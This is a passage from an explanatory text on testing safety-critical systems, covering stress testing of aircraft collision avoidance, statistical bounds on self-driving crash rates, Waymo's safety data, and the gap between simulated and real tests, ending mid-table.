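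Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as a compiled program with hidden internal state, so they could not start it from the middle of an encounter. Instead, their search chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same sequence of seeds always produces the same encounter, so the search could replay a promising sequence up to some point and then try new seeds. It recorded the sequences it had tried in a tree and spent most of its effort on the branches with the highest rewards, but also went back to branches it had rarely visited.

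The search covered 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated flights for each. The starting positions came from a model based on radar records of US airspace, adjusted to favour dangerous encounters. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The search found such failures in 18 of the 100 encounters. In one of them, ACAS X advised the first pilot to climb. During the five seconds before the pilot reacted, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the first aircraft was below the other when it began to climb towards it. ACAS X then reversed its advice, but the pilots again needed time to react, and the aircraft nearly collided 36 seconds into the encounter. In other cases, a pilot first manoeuvred against the advice and then followed it, which pilots don't normally do.

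The researchers chose dangerous starting positions and the search steered the aircraft towards each other, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In a set of nearly six million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had about 1.7 near mid-air collisions per 10,000, compared with 2.2 for TCAS.

Lee and colleagues also adapted the method to compare two systems. They run two simulations side by side with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and reward the search when ACAS X fails and TCAS doesn't. Developers can use this to find out whether a new version of their software fails in situations where the old one was safe.

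Which failure counts as "most likely" depends on the statistical model. In these simulations, pilots always obeyed the advice, taking five seconds to respond to the first instruction and three seconds for each later one. The search therefore could not find a failure caused by a pilot who reacts more slowly or disobeys. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of TCAS's advice to climb.

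Other researchers have since used adaptive stress testing on flight management systems, self-driving cars and language models, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025).

### When the search finds nothing

In the other 82 encounters, the search found no near mid-air collision, and Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. More simulations make a miss less likely but do not rule it out.

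A steam condenser benchmark shows that a search can miss violations that exist. A neural network controls the condenser, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds. None of the programs in the 2026 competition found a violation. But in the 2025 competition, which used the same benchmark, a program called FReaK found one in all ten runs, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK didn't take part in 2026.

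Some programs try to measure how strong the evidence is when a search finds no violation. Part-X, a variant of Ψ-TaLiRo, divides the space of inputs into regions and estimates what share of the space leads to a violation. On the first-gear requirement with smoothly changing inputs, it found no violation in ten runs and estimated the share at zero, with 95% confidence. With inputs that change in steps, it found violations in every run and estimated the share at between 22% and 59%. The estimate of zero therefore applied only to smooth inputs, but a real driver can press the pedal suddenly.

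For the same reason, a search over speeds, delays and road surfaces can't find a crash with a cyclist if the logical scenario doesn't include a cyclist. Hodge and colleagues try to widen the search by having a language model write the scenarios, including the layout of obstacles. A second model criticises each scenario for realism, a simulator runs the improved version, and the first model uses the results to write more. They report that this finds more edge cases and hazards than the methods they compared it with. It can still find only failures in scenarios that the models generate and the simulator can represent.

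### Proving that there is no failure

Reachability analysis can prove that a model is safe, because it follows all possible runs at once. Suppose the braking car approaches at no more than 20 m/s, responds within 0.2 s, can always brake at 7 m/s² or more, and orders full braking when the obstacle is 40 m away. The longest possible stop is

20 × 0.2 + 20² / (2 × 7) ≈ 32.6 m

so at least 7.4 m remain. This one calculation covers infinitely many combinations of speed, delay and braking, and no search could try them all.

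Most systems are too complicated for a single formula, so a program works in short time steps. It starts with the set of all allowed starting states, then computes a set that contains every state the system could reach one step later, whatever the disturbances. It repeats this until the end of the period. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the model is safe. The exact sets usually have awkward shapes, so the program encloses them in simpler, slightly larger ones. This keeps the proof valid but can cause a false alarm if an enlarged set contains a crash that the model could never reach.

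The method works poorly on large systems. The F-16 model in ARCH-COMP has 16 continuous variables, and dividing each variable's range into just ten pieces gives 10¹⁶ combinations. Programs that follow whole sets avoid this, but when the equations are nonlinear, the excess in each enclosure can grow from step to step until the result is useless. Lee and colleagues note that users of exhaustive methods often have to simplify the model or analyse only part of the system. One ARCH-COMP verification category covers systems whose continuous behaviour follows linear equations, which are the easiest to handle. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) records two programs taking part in that category, on eight problems. A car that steers by camera images is far harder to verify, because someone would have to describe mathematically every image the camera might take.

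FReaK combines the two approaches. It fits a linear model to a few simulations, computes which states that model can reach, and uses the result to choose the next input for the full simulator. It had the best results on 20 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues took from the 2025 competition, and *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) also uses it as the baseline. A violation confirmed by the full simulator stands even if the linear model is inaccurate. If FReaK finds no violation, the system may still have one, because a proof about the linear model may not hold for the system it approximates.

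## How much testing would show that failures are rare?

A search can find a failure without showing how often it would happen in ordinary use. To measure that, testers usually run the system under ordinary conditions and count what goes wrong. But serious failures are so rare that the test has to be very long. People in the United States drive more than 90 million miles for every road death, so a million miles without a death is very little evidence that a self-driving car is safe.

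### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car has the same probability p of a crash in every mile, and the miles are independent, meaning that what happens in one has no effect on the others. The probability of driving n miles without a crash is then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖ

The larger p is, the more surprising a long clean record would be. To find the value of p at which the record would have only a 5% chance, set the expression equal to 0.05:

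e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

After n miles without a crash, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below about 3/n per mile. The same rule works for hours, flights or test runs. If the braking car stops safely in 3,000 ordinary approaches to a stopped vehicle, the tester can say with the same confidence that its chance of a collision is below about 1 in 1,000 per approach.

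The 95% means that if the true rate were 3/n or higher, the car would have at most a one-in-twenty chance of finishing the test without a crash. A bound can still be calculated after a crash, but it is weaker. It rises to 4.7/n after one crash and 6.3/n after two.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this bound to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, it would have to drive

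3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph, day and night, would need 12.5 years.

Most good cars would fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would be expected to have three deaths in 275 million miles, and would have none only 5% of the time. A car with half the human death rate would have a clean record only 22% of the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the mileage for tests that allow failures:

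| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, from a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20%, if it is about this high | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is below the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

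In the second row, the 95% margin of error for a test that records x deaths is about 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. For that share to be 20%, x has to be about 96, and 96 deaths at the human rate take 8.8 billion miles. The test in the last row has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the car were only 5% better than human drivers, that test would need 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale. When they wrote, no known fleet had even 100 cars. Mileage has since become less of an obstacle. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million three months earlier. At that pace, they would cover another 275 million miles in about 16 months, although 11 billion would still take more than 50 years. A bigger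 improvement over human drivers takes fewer miles to prove. If a car really had 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, it would have a better than 80% chance of passing a test of about 580 million miles that allowed up to two deaths.

All these figures assume no prior knowledge of the car's safety, but engineers always have some. A mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describes a reply to Kalra and Paddock by the post's writer and colleagues, who instead ask how much safe driving adds to the confidence engineers already have. Suppose a car's death rate is either 1 per billion miles, which would be excellent, or 10 per billion, which is close to the human rate. If engineers consider the two equally likely beforehand, 275 million miles without a death cut the probability of the worse rate from 50% to about 8%. If they had already put it at 10% based on earlier evidence, the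 same miles cut it to about 1%. The post calls this approach more realistic but adds that strong claims remain hard to prove. The result also depends on whether the earlier evidence justified that much confidence.

### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, examines a typical one, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails, which is 1.14 million years for a single copy or 114 years for 10,000 copies running side by side. Using the zero-failure bound to show that a system meets the target would take three times as much testing.

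Butler and Finelli attribute a program's probability of failure to its environment, which sends the program an unpredictable sequence of inputs. The program itself doesn't wear out, and for a given input and internal state it is either always right or always wrong. A reliability figure therefore applies to a program in a particular environment.

Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that act infrequently. If a program acts once a day and engineers can test each action in a tenth of a second, they could meet the target after 1.3 years of testing. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is little waiting time to remove. Computing has become far cheaper since 1993, and a million simulated copies would complete ten billion hours in a little over a year. But the simulator would have to give those copies the right inputs, including the rare ones that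 cause failures.

Testers could also track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input dropped from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take about 340,000 years to appear.

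Engineers can also have three teams write the same program separately and let the system follow the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, then two versions fail together on only about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 in a trillion inputs

But people tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in the 1980s with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, and found far more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. To show that shared failures are rare enough, engineers would have to test the combined system for as long as they would test a single program. Butler and Finelli give an example in which two versions fail together a thousand times more often than independent versions would, yet a century of testing would probably reveal no shared failure.

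They saw two unattractive options. Engineers could either accept a less demanding target or stop trying to prove by experiment that the software meets the original one. Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, agreed, and in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* described the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified as "relatively modest".

### Testing dangerous situations more often

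Most miles are uneventful, so a test that skips them could be much shorter. Importance sampling does this without losing track of the true failure rate. Testers run dangerous situations more often than they occur in real traffic, then give each result a weight that corrects for this:

estimated crash rate = (1/N) × the sum of cᵢ × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

N is the number of runs, and cᵢ is 1 if run i ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. The situation in run i is xᵢ, which has probability p in real traffic and q in the test.

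Suppose that another vehicle cuts in front of the braking car in one approach out of 10,000, and that the car crashes in 1% of these cases and in no others. Its true crash rate is then one per million approaches. Testers run 20,000 simulations and include a cut-in in half of them:

| Situation | Real share (p) | Test share (q) | Weight (p/q) | Runs | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 10,000 | 100 |
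| No cut-in | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2 | 10,000 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 0.000001, which is correct. Without weighted sampling, the testers would have needed about 100 million approaches to see 100 crashes, 5,000 times as many.

Importance sampling works well only if testers already know roughly where the danger is, and it can go badly wrong otherwise. Suppose the car has a second fault, which causes a crash in one ordinary approach out of a million. The true rate is now two per million, but 10,000 ordinary runs have a 99% chance of missing the fault, which leaves the estimate at one per million. If the fault does appear, its single crash has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to 101 per million. The estimates are "unbiased", meaning that they average out to the right answer over many repetitions, but almost every individual estimate is wrong.

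Nobody can list the dangerous situations in real traffic in a two-row table. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains simulated drivers to create them. These drivers behave like the people in recorded traffic most of the time, but at critical moments they are more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The software records how much more likely and weights the results to correct for it. Unlike adaptive stress testing, it can therefore estimate an overall crash rate.

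Virtual drivers struggle to learn when to act dangerously because very few moments of a recorded drive are relevant to a crash, and the rest obscure them. Feng and colleagues removed the irrelevant moments from the training data and joined up the rest, which is why their method is called "dense". They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. Their method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. If the same factor applied to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, it would cut them to between 2,750 and 275,000. It may well not apply, because the experiment measured crashes, not deaths, and a safer car may fail in ways that the virtual drivers haven't learned to provoke.

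In Michigan Engineering (2023), Feng suggested also using the approach for medical robots and aerospace systems. For cars, researchers have continued to run virtual traffic on the Mcity track, including in the 2026 test that bypassed the car's perception software. Waymo has tried a different shortcut, simulating its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but it can't reveal new kinds of crashes that the software might cause or show how often the software would crash.

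### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo now has enough real driving to compare injury rates directly. Its latest comparison, which Waymo (2026) announced on 24 September, covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.032) | 0.21 | −95% |
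| Any reported injury | about 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | −82% |

The crash counts are derived from the differences that Waymo publishes, and the intervals are calculated from those counts with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses. Even the upper ends of the intervals are far below the benchmarks, so chance can't explain the overall result. The improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections were 96% less common than in the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% less common.

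For individual cities the evidence can be much thinner. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, where it had none. The zero-failure bound shows how much each of these zeros is worth:

| City | Million miles | Upper bound (3/n), per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
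| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Atlanta, human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes over the same distance, and would have none about 15% of the time. So the absence of such crashes there doesn't yet show that Waymo's cars are safer. Waymo also doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a meaningful comparison.

The benchmark comes from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes. It also raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.8, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed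 papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles. The newer figures are the company's own update.

An independent study by the insurer-funded IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general finding. It used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. According to TechSpot (2026), Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo's own figures for these two cities are much more favourable, but they cover later years and more serious crashes, and they use an adjusted benchmark. IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless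 mileage.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the data for such comparisons come from pre-mapped urban roads in cities without much snow. The human benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars, so it is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re addressed the age of the cars by including a separate comparison with recent models. In 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than those in recent models. Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

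Another possible problem is that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). A crash in an empty car can injure fewer people, whereas a human-driven car always contains at least a driver. This probably makes Waymo's injury figures look better, but it can't account for most of the difference. Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and they did so 95% less often than the benchmark.

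### When the assumptions fail

The 3/n bound applies to the average risk over the miles driven, so some miles can be more dangerous than others. But it requires failures to be independent, and cars that run the same software may fail together. Suppose a power cut switches off a city's traffic lights and 20 robotaxis crash that afternoon. If the fleet had previously driven n miles without a crash, the bound on the rate of such events would be 3/n per mile. Each event causes 20 crashes, so the bound on the crash rate would be 60/n. To lower that to 3/n, the fleet would have to drive 20 times as far without a crash.

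New software is a more frequent problem because, strictly, a clean record is evidence only about the version that produced it. Waymo's cars drove about 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026. If Waymo released a new version every month, and one version had no serious-injury crashes, the upper bound on its rate of such crashes would be 3/17 ≈ 0.18 per million miles, barely below the human benchmark of 0.21. The upper bound on its death rate would be about 16 times the US average.

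Waymo pools the data from all its versions, since splitting it by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Pooling is reasonable if each version is at least as safe as the last, but the pooled figures can't establish that. If the newest version were five times as dangerous as the average, we would expect it to cause only about one serious-injury crash in its first month. Waymo therefore relies on a separate safety review to approve each release.

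The environment changes as well. In November 2026 Waymo recalled 4,488 robotaxis because they had driven into closed freeway lanes 11 times (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Waymo had no final fix and took its cars off freeways. Failure-free miles on an open freeway give no upper bound on how often a car will enter a lane that roadworkers have just closed. The favourable comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. Human driving changes too. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, which raised the number of miles without a death needed to show a matching rate from 173 million to 275 million.

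Finally, the test has to contain the same mix of situations as real use. When Kalra and Paddock's report appeared, the software engineer Martyn Thomas wrote in a mailing-list discussion, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), that the miles count only if they are driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as human drivers face. Suppose a car drives 275 million miles without a death, but only 1% of those miles are in rain. The upper bound on the death rate in rain is then 3 per 2.75 million miles, or 109 per 100 million. If the car moves to a city where 10% of driving is in rain, the data are consistent with up to 10.9 deaths in rain per 100 million miles of all driving, ten times the human rate.

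Importance sampling depends on the mix even more directly, because its formula includes the real-traffic probabilities. If the testers assume that vehicles cut in front of the braking car once in 10,000 approaches, but the real rate is once in 2,000, they will estimate one crash per million when the true rate is five per million. Running more simulations would make them more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

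## When can a simulated result be trusted?

Even with the right mix of traffic, a simulated test can give the wrong result because the simulator may misrepresent the car, its sensors or the road. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and in the corresponding real one. It can cause false confidence, where a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, which can leave a dangerous fault in the car. It can also cause a false alarm, where the system fails only in simulation and engineers go looking for a fault that exists only in the simulator.

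Researchers often divide the gap into three parts. The perception gap is the difference between simulated and real sensor data. The actuation gap is the difference between how the simulated and the real vehicle respond to the same commands. Together they produce the behaviour gap, the difference in what the vehicle ends up doing.

A reality gap does not always change a test's verdict. Suppose that in the simulator the braking car detects a stopped vehicle at 40 m, travels 10 m before the brakes take hold and needs another 25 m to stop, which leaves 5 m. If the real camera looks through a dirty windscreen and detects the vehicle only at 33 m, the car needs 2 m more than it has and hits the vehicle, so the verdict changes. If the camera works as simulated but the real brakes slow the car at only 7.5 m/s² instead of 8, the braking distance grows to 26.7 m and the car still stops with 3.3 m to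 spare.

### A small car tested four ways

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) measured all three gaps with a small electric car that drove around a track in a 6 × 6 m laboratory. The car had a camera and a depth sensor with a range of 5 m. Motion-capture cameras recorded its position 100 times a second, with an error of less than a millimetre. The researchers also built a copy of the car and the track in a simulator, using photographs of the real floor.

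The study tested two driving systems. One was an end-to-end network trained on camera recordings of 50 real laps. The other was a modular system that grouped the depth sensor's readings into obstacles, planned a path around them, and used a separate controller to follow the path.

Each system went through four kinds of test. In the first, everything was simulated. In the second, a vehicle-in-the-loop test, the real car moved but its software received only simulated sensor data. The third was mixed reality, with virtual obstacles blended into the real sensor data. In the fourth, everything was real. The easier course had two obstacles on straight stretches, and the harder one had an obstacle on a bend and another just after it. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane:

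| System and course | All simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality | All real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easier course | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, easier course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, second room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
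| Modular, second room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the harder course, the simulator showed problems with the end-to-end system that did not occur in reality, and it missed real problems with the modular one. A developer choosing between them based on the simulated results would have picked the wrong one.

The second room had a cluttered background, a different floor and narrower lane markings. There the end-to-end system's results reversed, and it failed every real run but no simulated ones. The researchers think the simulated scenes lacked the visual changes that confused the network in the real room. Because the mismatch changed direction between rooms, a developer couldn't correct for it by assuming that the simulator is always too hard on end-to-end systems.

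There were few runs, so some of these differences could be due to chance. If the end-to-end system had the same chance of failing in simulation and in reality, its five failures in ten runs on the harder course would all occur in simulation only once in 252 times. Under the same assumption, the modular system's four failures would all occur in reality once in 26 times, which is weaker evidence of a difference.

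The exact match between mixed reality and reality also involved some luck. If a test fails half the time, even a perfect copy of it will produce the same number of failures over eight runs only about one time in five. The kinds of failure are better evidence that mixed reality worked. In both mixed reality and reality, the modular system collided twice at the same place and left its lane twice at slightly different places. In the vehicle-in-the-loop test, it hit a different obstacle.

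### Tracing the cause

To find out why the modular system failed, the researchers bypassed its obstacle detection and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The car then completed all eight real runs and all eight simulated ones. Its planner, controller and motors had not changed, so the detection must have contributed to the four real failures. On the harder course, the obstacles came into view late, and the simulated depth sensor gave the detector cleaner data than the real one.

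With the true positions, the simulated and real paths also became more alike, and the Fréchet distance between them fell from 1.37 m to 0.25 m. This distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let a dog follow one path while its owner walks the other, if neither may turn back.

The real car's motion may also have played a part, because the two vehicle-in-the-loop runs that failed used simulated sensor data, as did the all-simulated runs that succeeded. But two failures in eight runs could easily be chance.

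The end-to-end system has no separate detector to bypass, but comparing the second and third kinds of test isolates the effect of the sensor data, because the real car moved in both and only that data differed. On the harder course, replacing the simulated images with mixed ones cut the failures from five out of five to none. The network had learned from real images, and the simulated ones looked very different. On a measure of similarity to the real images, where 1 means identical, simulated images with obstacles scored 0.21 and mixed ones 0.93. The high score for mixed images is expected, because most of each one is the real camera's picture.

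The researchers measured the actuation gap by sending the same commands to the real car and the simulated one. In three seconds of straight driving, the real car covered 2.87 m and the simulated car went 0.87 m farther. In left turns, the real car's turning radius was 1.79 m and the simulated car's was 0.81 m smaller. In right turns, the radii differed by only 0.16 m, perhaps because someone had tuned the simulated steering on right turns.

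These errors are large, but they had much less effect once a controller used the car's position to correct its course. When both cars followed the same waypoints, their paths differed by 7 to 13 cm on most routes and by 38 cm in sharp turns. Feedback can't make up for poor perception in the same way, because a controller doesn't steer around an obstacle that the detector hasn't reported.

The two systems drove in 126 of the experiment's 311 runs, and the rest tested actuation and sensor data. A toy-sized car indoors doesn't reproduce the suspension or weight distribution of a full-size one, and the study used only two tracks. The obstacles stood still, so the results don't show how well a simulator imitates the reactions of other drivers. The simulator's images were not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the perception gap. The researchers expect full-size cars and industrial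 simulators to have similar problems, though to a different degree.

An earlier experiment with a small car, *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), also found that simulation can either underestimate or overestimate failures. It tested three lane-keeping networks on a real car and in simulation. The steering angles were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' paths were not. With degraded camera images, the real car failed more often and more severely than the simulated one. With adversarial attacks, which are changes to an image designed to fool a network, the simulated car failed more often.

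Stocco and colleagues had no motion-capture system, so they estimated the real car's position from its own camera images, which makes the comparison of paths less certain. Even with an imperfect simulator, they could use the networks' uncertainty in simulation to pick the tests worth repeating on the real car and halve the number of physical tests.

### How often does the gap change a verdict?

Nobody knows how often a simulated test of a driving system gives the wrong verdict. Researchers have mostly worked on reducing the gap between simulation and reality. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 179 proposed or tested a way to do so. The reviewers sorted the measurements of the gap into four main groups: sensor data and perception (107 studies), driving behaviour (96), vehicle dynamics (37) and safety outcomes such as collisions (34).

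To show that a flaw in a simulator matters, a study has to show that the flaw changes how the system behaves and that the changed behaviour alters the verdict. Sharper images may not change a car's braking, but a delay of a few milliseconds can make the car crash instead of stopping if it was already close to the limit. Only 61 of the studies used measurements from at least two of the four families, and three used all four. The review's data can't show how many of these studies connected the measurements. The 89 studies that tested no driving function could not have observed a changed verdict.

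Lambertenghi and colleagues call for collections of paired simulated and real runs that report missed failures and false alarms separately. A single agreement rate can mislead. Suppose a car would really fail in 10 of 1,000 scenarios, and a simulator catches eight of those failures but also gives 20 false alarms. Its results would be correct in 97.8% of the scenarios, compared with 99% for a useless simulator that passes every run.

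### When simulators give different results

Simulators can also differ from one another. Borg and colleagues (2021), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, ran the same scenarios for a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators. The tests revealed different safety violations in each, and the cars and pedestrians moved differently. At least one simulator must be wrong when this happens, but the comparison doesn't show which.

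Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that agreement between simulators does not establish agreement with reality. Researchers have tried running several simulators and trusting the results on which they agree, but two simulators may share errors, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did, because they use the same tyre model or both leave out reflections from wet roads.

A single simulator may also give different results when testers repeat a run with the same settings. Engineers call such a test flaky. *Evaluating the impact of flaky simulators on testing autonomous driving systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2024) reports that flaky tests are common. One possible cause is timing. If the simulator and the driving software run as separate programs, an image may arrive slightly earlier in one run than in the next, and the closed loop can amplify that difference until the vehicle takes a different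 path.

If a scenario ends in a crash in 30% of runs, a tester who runs it once has a 70% chance of seeing a pass, and one who runs it five times still has a 17% chance of seeing only passes. Flakiness can also misdirect an automated search, which may follow a score that was low by chance.

Repeatable results aren't necessarily more accurate. On the harder course, the modular system succeeded in every simulated run, but the real car failed half the time. Real test results also vary from run to run, and a simulator that always produces the same result can hide that variation. Testers therefore need to repeat both simulated and real runs to tell how much of a difference comes from the simulator and how much from ordinary variation.

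### How engineers qualify a simulator

Qualifying a simulator means gathering evidence that its results are good enough for a stated use. Engineers first write down the claim they want to support and the largest error they can accept. They then run matched tests in simulation and in reality, using the same software, corresponding scenarios and the same oracle. Finally, they limit the simulator's use to conditions like those in the matched tests.

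Suppose the claim is that the braking car stops short of a stationary vehicle on dry roads at up to 20 m/s. Engineers draw 19 scenarios at random from that range and run each one both in the simulator and on a track with a foam car. Across the 19 scenarios, the simulator's largest overestimate of the remaining gap is 1.4 m.

If the next scenario comes from the same range, it is as likely as any of the other 19 to have the largest overestimate of the 20. So there is at most a one in 20 chance that the simulator overestimates the gap in that scenario by more than 1.4 m. At that level of risk, the engineers can accept a simulated gap of more than 1.4 m as a pass. If it is between zero and 1.4 m, the result is inconclusive, and they test the scenario on the track.

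This is a simple case of conformal prediction, which Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest as one way to deal with the remaining gap. With n matched runs, the chance that the next overestimate exceeds all the earlier ones is at most

1 / (n + 1)

The engineers would need 999 matched runs to reduce it to one in 1,000. The guarantee also applies to the mix of scenarios as a whole, not to each one. The overall figure can look good even if the simulator is always badly wrong at 20 m/s, provided only a few scenarios are that fast. The guarantee doesn't cover icy roads, which were not in the mix.

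Engineers can also use matched runs to correct a simulator's average. The review mentions a method called Sim2Val that does this with a statistical technique called control variates. In its simplest form, the estimate is

real average + (average of all simulated runs − average of the matched simulated runs)

Suppose the car stops 3.2 m short on average in 20 real runs, and the simulator gives 3.9 m for the same scenarios. Over 10,000 scenarios from the same mix, the simulated average is 4.3 m, so the 20 matched scenarios were slightly harder than usual. The corrected estimate is 3.2 + (4.3 − 3.9) = 3.6 m. The simulator's 0.7 m overestimate cancels out because it is in both simulated averages.

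How much the correction helps depends on how strongly the simulated and real results are correlated. Suppose both vary by the same amount. If their correlation is 0.9, the corrected estimate is about as precise as an average of 100 real runs. If it is below 0.5, the corrected estimate is less precise than the average of the 20 real runs alone.

A new camera, retrained driving software or an update to the simulator can invalidate some of this evidence. Engineers then have to decide which matched tests to repeat. If only the camera has changed, for example, earlier measurements of the brakes may still be valid.

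### ISO/PAS 34506

Until recently there was no international agreement on how to judge a simulator for testing automated vehicles. On 7 October 2026, ISO (2026) published ISO/PAS 34506, a publicly available specification (PAS) that sets out a scheme for qualifying the "virtual test environments" developers use to evaluate automated driving systems. The scheme covers open-loop and closed-loop set-ups. In its summary of the draft, ISO gave model-in-the-loop and software-in-the-loop tests as examples and said the scheme might extend to tests with real hardware or a real vehicle.

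According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, the specification provides for qualifying a simulation environment at three levels: its performance, the process of developing it, and its usage. For the braking car, a performance check might compare simulated and real stopping distances, a development check might examine how the simulator's makers test each new version, and a usage check might establish whether testers kept to the speeds and road surfaces for which they had evidence. An accurate simulator can still give misleading results if testers use it for icy roads without having compared its results with tests on real ones.

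The specification doesn't cover the validation of individual models, such as those of a sensor or a vehicle's motion, so engineers need separate evidence for them. Good models may still work badly together, for instance if the simulator delivers camera images too late. The specification also doesn't evaluate the driving system, so a dangerous car can fail its tests in a fully qualified simulator.

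The work behind the ISO specification began with a project at Transport Canada, the federal transport department, which ran from October 2020 to March 2022 with 900,000 dollars of funding, according to Centre d’innovation en matière de réglementation's *Établissement de nouvelles méthodes d’essai*. Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*, developed a way to compare virtual and real results for a given operational design domain and test objective. They checked it with track tests at Transport Canada's test centre and used the findings to write a qualification procedure. Anctil and Khastgir later led the work on the ISO specification. Highways News reports that manufacturers can use the specification to support their applications under a new United Nations regulation, though they must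 still meet the regulation's requirements.

### Fidelity depends on the claim

Fidelity is how accurately a simulator reproduces chosen properties of the real thing, and the claim at issue determines which properties to choose. An error matters only if it could change the conclusion, and the same error can be fatal to one conclusion and harmless to another. For the braking car:

| Claim | What the simulator has to get right | What it may get wrong |
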